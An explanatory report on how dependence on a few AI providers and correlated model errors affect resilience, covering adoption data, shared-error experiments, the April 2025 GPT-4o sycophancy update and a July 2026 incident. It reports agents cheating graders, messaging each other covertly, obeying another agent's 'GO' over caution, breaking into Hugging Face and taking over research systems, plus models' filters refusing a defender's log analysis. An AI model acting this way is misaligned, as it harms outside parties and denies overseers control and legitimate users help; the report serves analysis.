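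Outsiders learned about Anthropic's cloud contracts only because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose large commitments. Anthropic still did not name the two customers that supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. OpenAI has postponed its share sale to 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), so nobody can yet make the same comparison for its suppliers. Regulators in some industries can demand more information under rules for critical suppliers. But a regulator that asks every bank for a list of vendors learns only about the banks' direct suppliers. If a bank listed Cursor, the regulator would have to ask Cursor to learn that it relies on Anthropic.

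### How badly firms need it

Dependence on a few suppliers poses little danger if the tool they supply is optional. Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on who is counting, as the investor Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*, which compares surveys by the consultancy McKinsey and the US Census Bureau with payments data from Ramp. The Census figure below is as cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026.

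| Who measured | What counts as use | Share | What the measurer sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | A respondent says the organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function | Nearly 90% | Consulting |
| Ramp | A customer paid for an AI product that month | 56.8% | Cards, bill payment, a router |
| Census Bureau | A firm reports using AI | About 22% | Nothing (a public agency) |

More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while most American firms are small. The Census figure is therefore the best guide to firms in general, though it counts a hairdresser and a hospital chain equally. All three measures count each firm once, whether losing AI would barely affect it or force it to close.

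Spending gives some idea of how much firms depend on AI. Kharazian finds that the median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1 per cent of spenders is about $10,200. That top 1 per cent, mostly venture-backed technology and finance companies, accounts for 80 per cent of what Ramp's businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Given how little it spends, a typical firm on Ramp could probably manage without AI for a week.

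Ramp's economists also found, Freedom Bunker reports, that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most of the work, since software working on its own would keep running through the weekend. If so, someone is usually present who can notice when the AI fails and take over.

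This is reassuring about most AI use, but it is much weaker evidence about critical uses, because the economists counted tokens, the small pieces of text that developers bill for. An ambulance service might depend on a model for a few hundred short requests a day, too few to visibly change the total.

The harm from an outage also depends on which work relies on AI. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. A delay in writing software seldom endangers anyone immediately, but engineers also repair software when it breaks, so an AI outage might slow them down just when other systems need fixing. Customer support's share of this spending grew from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October, so dependence can evidently change faster than annual surveys would record.

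### Whether customers could switch

Many firms already have a second model. Of Ramp's businesses, 56.8 per cent pay for AI, so at least 28.6 per cent (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or about half of those that pay, must pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. A year earlier, only 16.6 per cent paid Anthropic, while OpenAI's share was the same as now, so much of Anthropic's growth probably came from firms that already paid another provider.

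Paying for two models does not by itself give an organisation failover, the ability to switch work to a backup when the main system fails. If the marketing department uses ChatGPT and the engineers use Claude, both teams may be unprepared to do their work on the other's model.

Contracts do little to stop customers from leaving. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* calls the contracts "not particularly restrictive", based on what businesses have told Kharazian, and adds that switching between models is getting easier. Ramp has an interest in that last claim because easy switching is the selling point of its router, but firms' rapid adoption of Claude supports it.

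The remaining obstacles to switching are technical and vary with the task. An employee who drafts letters with one chatbot can open another in a minute. A company whose support chatbot follows long instructions written for one model has to test those instructions on the new model, which might take days. A hospital may have to check a diagnostic tool again. Firms can do most of this work in advance, but a firm that starts during an outage will compete for help and computing capacity with everyone else who waited.

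Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines, are the most independent substitute. In recent years the best of them have trailed the best closed models by months. That gap is small for emergency use, since a support desk that coped with last spring's models can do so again. A firm with its own copy can also keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model. Ramp Economics Lab's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* lists DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, twice among the fastest-rising vendors, along with services that give quick access to cheaper models. But a vendor can rise fast from a very low base, and a firm with its own copy of a model still needs chips to run it.

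### Whether the others have room

The surviving providers may lack chips. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three big clouds as short of capacity. *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (IT Masters Mag, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers use the new capacity almost as fast as it arrives. Executives have reason to tell investors that demand is strong. *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (Qian, 2026) offers better evidence, noting that Google's parent company has been buying more computing power from outsiders to serve its own customers.

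Synergy's market shares allow a rough estimate of how much capacity other providers would need to replace AWS. If AWS disappeared, they would have to take on its 26 per cent of the market in addition to the 74 per cent they already serve, an increase of about 35 per cent. At the present growth rate of 55 per cent a year, adding that much capacity would take about eight months. The calculation treats revenue as capacity, and the complete loss of AWS is an extreme case because its data centres are spread across many parts of the world. Still, the other providers would need far more spare capacity than they are likely to keep.

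A fault in a model is easier to recover from than the loss of a data centre. If Anthropic had to withdraw Claude because of a dangerous flaw, the chips that run it would be intact and idle, and their owners could load another model onto them. This would take some engineering, because Google's and Amazon's chips need different software from Nvidia's. It would probably also need Anthropic's consent, since Anthropic has paid for the capacity.

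Rationing would help in either case. If computing use follows spending, the 99 per cent of businesses outside Ramp's top group need only a fifth of the total. A surviving provider with modest spare capacity could serve them by turning away the heaviest users. But those users pay it the most, and some may be companies like Cursor, through which thousands of smaller firms reach a model. A provider that wanted to keep hospitals and waterworks running would first have to find out which of its customers serve them.

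### Exposure, probability and duration

A supplier's market share shows how many customers would be affected if it failed completely, but not how likely that is or how long recovery would take. Suppose that, of 10,000 firms, 45 per cent use a supplier that is down for one hour a year and 5 per cent use another that is down for twenty. The large supplier's customers lose 4,500 hours a year in total, and the small supplier's customers lose 10,000. A large supplier may well be more reliable than a small one, because it can afford better engineers and more backup sites.

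A lasting failure at the large supplier would still be harder to recover from, because all 4,500 of its customers would be looking for a replacement at once. The small supplier's 500 customers could probably find capacity at other suppliers.

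## Controlled experiments: whether different models make the same mistakes

A hospital that buys a second AI model to check the first needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is wrong, and whether both give the same wrong answer. A doctor who sees two different answers knows that something is wrong, but a wrong answer that both models give looks like confirmation.

Researchers can measure both by giving many models the same questions. Most of this work is recent, but part of it repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers.

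### Multiple-choice tests

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They took most of their data from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

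When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance predicts.

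Buying models from different companies does little to reduce this. On Helm, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time if they came from different companies, and about 62 per cent if they came from the same one. Accuracy had a larger effect. If each model is one standard deviation above average (better than about five models in six), the estimate rises to 74 per cent. Sharing a company or a basic design mattered more among the open models on Hugging Face, adding 7 or 8 percentage points.

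Some pairs were much closer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of these. Using one to check the other would have caught almost none of these mistakes. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

The 60 per cent measures how often, when both models are wrong, someone comparing their answers would miss the mistake. It is not the error correlation ρ and can't be used in the formula for the effective number, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong.

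Developers often use a model, called a judge, instead of people to mark other models' answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by using a strong model's own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. This could hinder repair, because a developer who tests a fix with a judge that has the same fault may see a good score and release a model that is still broken.

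They also tested hiring, where Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts that a shared algorithm can do harm. Twenty models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, 20 firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same 15 people, and the other 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If each firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get none. When each firm used a model chosen at random from the twenty, about 20 per cent got none.

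An applicant can usually recover from one firm's rejection by applying to another, but not if every firm rejects them for the same mistaken reason. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a failure that defeats recovery. But some of the 20 per cent were probably unsuited to the job, and real firms have to fill their vacancies. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of the 60 applicants. Those who found jobs were more likely to get an employer they preferred if all the firms used the same model, because the firms' favourites had more offers to choose from. The firms did worst with one shared model and best with the latest models from several companies. The latest models were more alike in their errors than a random selection of models, but their accuracy helped the firms more than greater variety did.

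### Forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with outcomes known by the end of 2025. A model's error on each question was the probability it gave for yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro compares these figures with the 0.1 to 0.3 usual among human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

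That conclusion goes too far, because this way of measuring error gives high correlations even for forecasters who have nothing in common. Both forecasters' probabilities turn out too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. If two people pick random numbers between 0 and 1 as their forecasts, and half the questions turn out yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, about the same as the models'. The human figures are a fair comparison only if they were calculated in the same way on similar questions.

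Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't cancel errors in the same direction. Finding out what else they share would require comparing their forecasts separately for questions that ended in yes and those that ended in no.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, human forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would later predict. But they also moved towards the actual outcome, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models' predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

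This is weak evidence that no influence exists. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. It also measured the influence of models that came out later. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy a model, since their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model's. People who know less about a subject may be more willing to defer to a model.

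Before ChatGPT, human errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, a human forecaster would not be a fully independent backup for a failing model. But five subject areas is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions.

Begin and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong, a method that gives random guessers a correlation of zero. In their simulated prediction market, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bought shares in whichever of two answers they believed. The ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies to about 1.5. The ten-copy market was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

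Models from different developers shared fewer errors. Across four small open models, the average correlation between models from different developers was 0.40, which makes ten mixed agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. This is a hard case because the questions come from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Each question also had only one wrong option, so any two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer.

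The researchers traced part of the similarity to preference training, a late stage of development in which a model learns to give the answers people prefer. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, before and after this stage. The correlation between runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. This shows that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself, but not that it makes different companies' models more alike. That could happen if the companies train their models towards similar preferences.

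### Programs by people and by coding agents

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment remains the model for this research. They found 45 faults in 27 missile programs written by their students, and about half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle. They remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail in 231 of a million cases and another in 37, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

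Supporters of N-version programming blamed the result on careless methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. They added that a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities had reached the same conclusion.

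Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random test cases, and the researchers ran these 48 on a million more.

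Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when only 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and most of those programs failed on exactly the same cases.

They had made the same geometry mistake. One of the launch conditions depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a circle just wide enough for the two outermost points contains all three. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, though none of Codex's programs failed.

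The agents' programs failed about 390 times per million on average, compared with 700 for the students' programs in 1986. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, warns against concluding that agents program better than people, because later studies with human programmers also found much lower error rates than in 1986.

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average and at most 419 times. Voting seems to have removed nearly all the individual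 mistakes and left the shared one about the circle.

A single specification can't show how common such mistakes are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote in five programming languages for 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and had groups of the rest vote. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote among five. This is 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which would have brought reliability to roughly 0.95. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24 per cent.

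Programs were more likely to fail together on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted number. On edge cases, 72 per cent of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts, compared with about 66 per cent on ordinary inputs. This matters for resilience because emergencies tend to produce unusual inputs.

Test results can also hide shared causes of failure. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and found one problem on which 34 programs had failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the 34 had the same flaw. They used only overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, although the problem was about how values were arranged on it.

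In these contests, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more. Both findings can be true because Kim's group counted identical wrong answers and Nogueira's counted failures on the same tests. Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues that supports Kim's result. It is still uncertain whether progress in AI makes models fail more alike in every kind of work.

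### Predicting which models fail together

An organisation can't test every pair of models on every task. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a warning sign that would require less testing. They had 38 models respond repeatedly to 100 open-ended prompts and ran the texts through a compression program, which makes files smaller by finding repeated patterns. If two models' texts compress much better together than separately, the models write with similar patterns. Tieman and Markou corrected for similarities that come only from using the same characters equally often, then compared the models' mistakes on questions from ten unrelated tests.

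Pairs of models with less similar writing patterns shared fewer wrong answers. The average score for shared failure was about half as high for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. Similarity in the meaning of the texts did not predict shared failure when it was the only measure used.

The relation had the same direction in all ten tests, but it was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). A hospital could use the method to shortlist second models, but it would still have to test them on its own cases.

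### Whether the correlations are real

Models may agree on a wrong answer because one wrong option is especially attractive. Kim and colleagues' estimates of chance agreement assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, so they probably exaggerate how unusual the agreement is. Tieman and Markou use the other 36 models' answers to estimate how likely models are to make the same mistake on each question, then subtract the agreement this would produce. After this correction, pairs of models still failed together more than expected on average. The correction may even remove too much, because if every model chooses the same wrong option as a result of learning from the same web pages, that is a shared failure, but it is subtracted as if it were chance.

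When models make the same mistake, an organisation that relies on them suffers the same harm whatever the reason. Knight and Leveson likewise wrote of their programs that, in operation, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for multiple-choice tests. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake. This distorts the results most for the best models, which make few real mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 30 of which have a wrong key, and the models' real mistakes are independent. Two weak models that each get 40 per cent of the questions wrong would appear to share about 180 mistakes, but both would actually be right on only 11 of those questions. Two strong models that each get 5 per cent wrong would appear to share 31 mistakes, and both would actually be right on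 27 of those questions. Some of the rise in agreement among more accurate models may therefore come from faulty keys.

Errors in the answer keys can't explain all the findings. The Google and Writer models gave the same wrong answers on more than a fifth of the Helm questions, and a usable test could not have that many wrong keys. The mistake about the circle is an error in geometry, regardless of what the reference program outputs. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other disagreements in that experiment come from an ambiguity in the specification. In those cases, the agents may simply have read an unclear sentence differently from the people who wrote the reference program.

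Models may also have seen the test questions during training. This should usually make their errors look less correlated, because a model that has memorised an answer gets it right, so the question isn't counted among its errors. When Spiro left out 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. Nogueira and colleagues add that if memorised solutions explained their results, the strongest models should fail most alike, but they failed least alike.

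Leaks could have the opposite effect in the missile experiment. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same flawed solutions. This shared training would be a real common cause of failure, but agents might make more varied mistakes on an unpublished task.

The age of the tested models is less of a concern than it was a year ago. Kim, Spiro and Begin studied models that companies have since replaced, but two studies that included models from 2026 also found shared failures. Ron and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.6, and Tieman and Markou included GPT-5.6.

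### From a shared wrong answer to an emergency

A shared wrong answer would cause widespread harm at once only if many organisations asked their models similar questions at about the same time and acted on the answers before anyone checked them. Suppose two widely used models both miss the same rare heart condition. Hospitals would see such patients one at a time over months, and other hospitals would still have working staff and equipment. The deaths would be irreversible, but the health service would keep functioning and could correct the fault once somebody found it. Automated trading comes closer to meeting these conditions, because many programs may react to the same prices within seconds.

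Shared errors do more to delay the discovery of such a fault. If comparing the two models doesn't reveal it, the hospital has to wait until an autopsy, a doctor's suspicion or a pattern in the death records exposes it.

Such experiments also can't establish how often models fail together in very rare circumstances. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million cases represented about twenty years of operation. Even a test that large would probably not include a joint failure that happens once in a billion cases.

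### What mixing providers still gains

Mixing helped in every experiment that compared a mixed group with a single model or program. Three of the comparisons below compare a mixed group with using the same model throughout. The two missile experiments compare a vote among three programs with a single program. Their entries in the last column are derived from how often each program failed on its own.

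| What the experiment measured | Without mixing | With mixing | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of ten forecasting agents, in independent forecasters | 1.4 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Share of the possible gain from a vote among five programs | 24% | 44% | 100% |
| Applicants whom none of 20 firms interviews | 75% | About 20% | 0.3% |
| Failures per million, programs by students | 700 | 40 | About 1 |
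| Failures per million, programs by coding agents | 387 | 131 | Less than 1 |

Knight and Leveson reported that voting cut the failures of the students' programs by a factor of about 17. An engineer who used voting would have gone wrong only by assuming that the programs failed independently and promising one failure in a million when the true figure was forty in a million.

Mixing models doesn't always beat using the best one alone. In the contests, the best mixed pair reached a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone. Nogueira and colleagues also found that, for one pair of weak models, voting among five programs did worse than using one. A firm that knows which model is best at its task may therefore do better to follow that model's answers and use a second model only to flag possible errors.

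Suppose the main model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a second model from another company is wrong on 50 of those 100. If they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, as on Helm, they agree on 30. A person who checks every disagreement will find the other 70 mistakes. That person will also spend time on cases where only the second model was wrong, but a second copy of the main model would have exposed far fewer mistakes.

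The benefit of adding a second model depends on which model is added. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were the pair whose failures overlapped least. They achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain from a five-program vote, compared with 44 per cent on average.

Changing a model's prompts or settings is easier than mixing developers, but the results are mixed. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. This raised their combined value from about 1.6 independent forecasters to 2.05, nearly as much as mixing developers achieved. Making the answers more random also lowered the correlation, but at the highest setting accuracy fell from about 70 to 62 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the instructions made almost no difference when models wrote programs.

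None of these tricks helps if the provider goes down, because every copy stops at once. A second provider helps even if its model makes all the same mistakes as the first. The experiments measure wrong answers, so they give no reason to expect two companies' services to fail at the same time. A hospital that needs its system to keep running may get much more from a second provider than a hospital that hopes the second model will catch errors.

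A check that works differently can protect better than another model. For software, Ghanem recommends mathematical proofs and tools that use fixed rules to search code for known kinds of error. Within the kinds of fault they cover, these checks can catch ones that a model misses, but they can't detect a mistake in the specification itself.

Longer testing can also help. The mistake about the circle caused a failure in about one random case in 2,400, so a program with this mistake had a better than 90 per cent chance of passing the 200-case test. A test of 10,000 cases would have caught it about 98 per cent of the time, provided the engineers had a correct program to compare it with.

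## Faults and attacks that reach every copy of a model

Models from different companies share some of their mistakes, but copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same defects. Copies with the same defect can still give different answers, because most products choose words partly at random and a provider can give each copy different instructions.

A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also change every copy with one update, which may fix a fault for everyone or spread a new one.

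### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI gave them all the same default personality. The update reached at most that many people, since some wouldn't have opened ChatGPT during those few days.

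The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding good answers, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

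OpenAI had taken the usual precaution of trying the update on a small number of users first, but those users liked the new version, so the trial didn't expose its flattery. A larger trial would probably have given the same result, since OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of approval that had caused the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went with the good scores.

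By Sunday, complaints from users and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and this quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, including less than two days for the repair.

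Central control clearly sped the repair, because one team corrected the model for every user and nobody had to install anything. The service easily passes the first two parts of the recovery test, because other companies' models and the older GPT-4o still worked, and OpenAI had kept both the old version and a way to send it out.

Irreplaceable loss is harder to rule out. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them. If a real patient had acted on such advice, no rollback could have undone the harm. OpenAI's two accounts include no estimate of how many people were harmed. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users were harmed, that would be 500 people, too scattered for any single hospital to notice a pattern. Society could keep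 working despite such irreversible losses.

The quick repair also depended on users noticing the fault. Flattery is visible in ordinary conversation, unlike a medical error that affects only a few kinds of patient.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, copies of OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test of how well the models could break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, and intended each to work alone without internet access.

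*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 of these then joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

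Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, so they tried to find a way to make the automatic grader pass them anyway. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the grader worked. This effort was pointless because many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted those answers. The agents kept going because a paper about the test describes a stricter grader that also checks how an agent found its answer.

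According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of running their first command there, they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

### How far the shared model explains it

About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, some copies also learned to leave notes for one another where OpenAI had not provided a way to communicate, and the training rewarded this.

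That history made the behaviour likely to return. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal software store that agents had been using to pass messages, which erased everything they had written there. When the tests resumed, new copies were exchanging messages again within about a day, because every copy of the model still had the tendency to write them. Two groups set up message boards separately, and the agent that started the larger board did not know about the other.

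OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most 6 per cent of them used the main message board and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack. These percentages cover several models, so the rate for the research model alone may have been higher.

The difficulty of an agent's task had a large effect on which copies of the same model went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Eckhardt and Lee had explained why different programs, too, fail together on difficult inputs.

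When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and supporting software that customers get, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that result and describes the experiments as preliminary in its technical report. If the result holds up, the same defect in a model's weights can cause far less harm in one product than in another.

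### How far communication explains it

Communication between the agents turned many separate attempts into one attack. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read private files from a Hugging Face server. According to Wijk and colleagues, the share of agents active on the message board that were taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

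The agents also divided the work. One agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

Messages from other agents could override an agent's caution. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Occasionally, messages made an agent more cautious. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be deceptive, and the first dropped the idea.

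Agents didn't need identical weights to join the attack, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. These copies produced about a tenth of the transcripts from agents that used the message board, but made up only about a twentieth of the attackers. They may have been less willing to take part, or more of them may have stopped running before the attack began. Both models came from OpenAI and probably had similar training, so the incident can't show whether another company's agents would have behaved the same way.

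The incident therefore began as a common-mode failure and grew as a cascade. Shared training gave many copies the same tendency to cheat and to look for one another, and the copies then sent each other passwords and instructions. A different model might have been less prone to this behavior, and real isolation would have prevented the agents from sharing what they discovered.

OpenAI had planned to isolate the agents, but it had given them access to the same software store. Reliability engineers would call both the store and the model coupling factors. An organisation that runs many agents could therefore check what they can all write to as well as what they can all reach on the internet.

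### Detection and containment

The dates below come from the technical report by OpenAI, except the lockout on 13 July, which comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
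| 5–6 July | OpenAI repairs the software store after an outage, having found that agents had taken control of it |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the research model and its close relatives |
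| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

OpenAI had the power to stop every agent from the start, but for most of this time its managers did not know they needed to. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert of 19 July. The managers who handled the outage in early July did not understand that agents were using the store to communicate.

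Most of the attack ended for a different reason. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once, and activity then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. If they are right, central control did stop much of the attack, but by accident, since OpenAI did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until eight days later.

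Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, using a monitoring system in which AI models sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords, but still didn't know which model the attackers had used. Its recovery was therefore well advanced before the company that controlled the attackers could help.

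Once OpenAI understood the incident, central control let staff stop the test within hours and block it from starting again. Finding every version of the model took longer, even inside one company, as the discovery on 29 July shows. If the model had been open-weight and thousands of outsiders had held copies, nobody could have been sure of shutting down every copy.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it tested this afterward, on monitors it had improved with the incident in mind, so they may do less well against a new kind of failure.

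### What they had to repair

The agents had damaged OpenAI's systems as well. By 19 July, some had gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began to rebuild the computers, their database and their storage. It reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The hundreds of agents in the attack focused on one main victim while most other organisations operated as usual, so outside help was plentiful. Hugging Face hired outside investigators, and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike. The incident shows that copies of one model can work together to do harm, but it was nothing like losing a service that thousands of firms need at once.

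Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to work out what the attackers had done. The models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained many real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. With it, the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days.

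The blocked requests are a small example of a shared rule that disables a repair tool. The models were all running, but they refused the same kind of work when a defender needed it. A second commercial provider didn't help because it had a similar filter, but a model with different rules did. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack. Without that model, the staff could presumably have read the records by hand, though more slowly.

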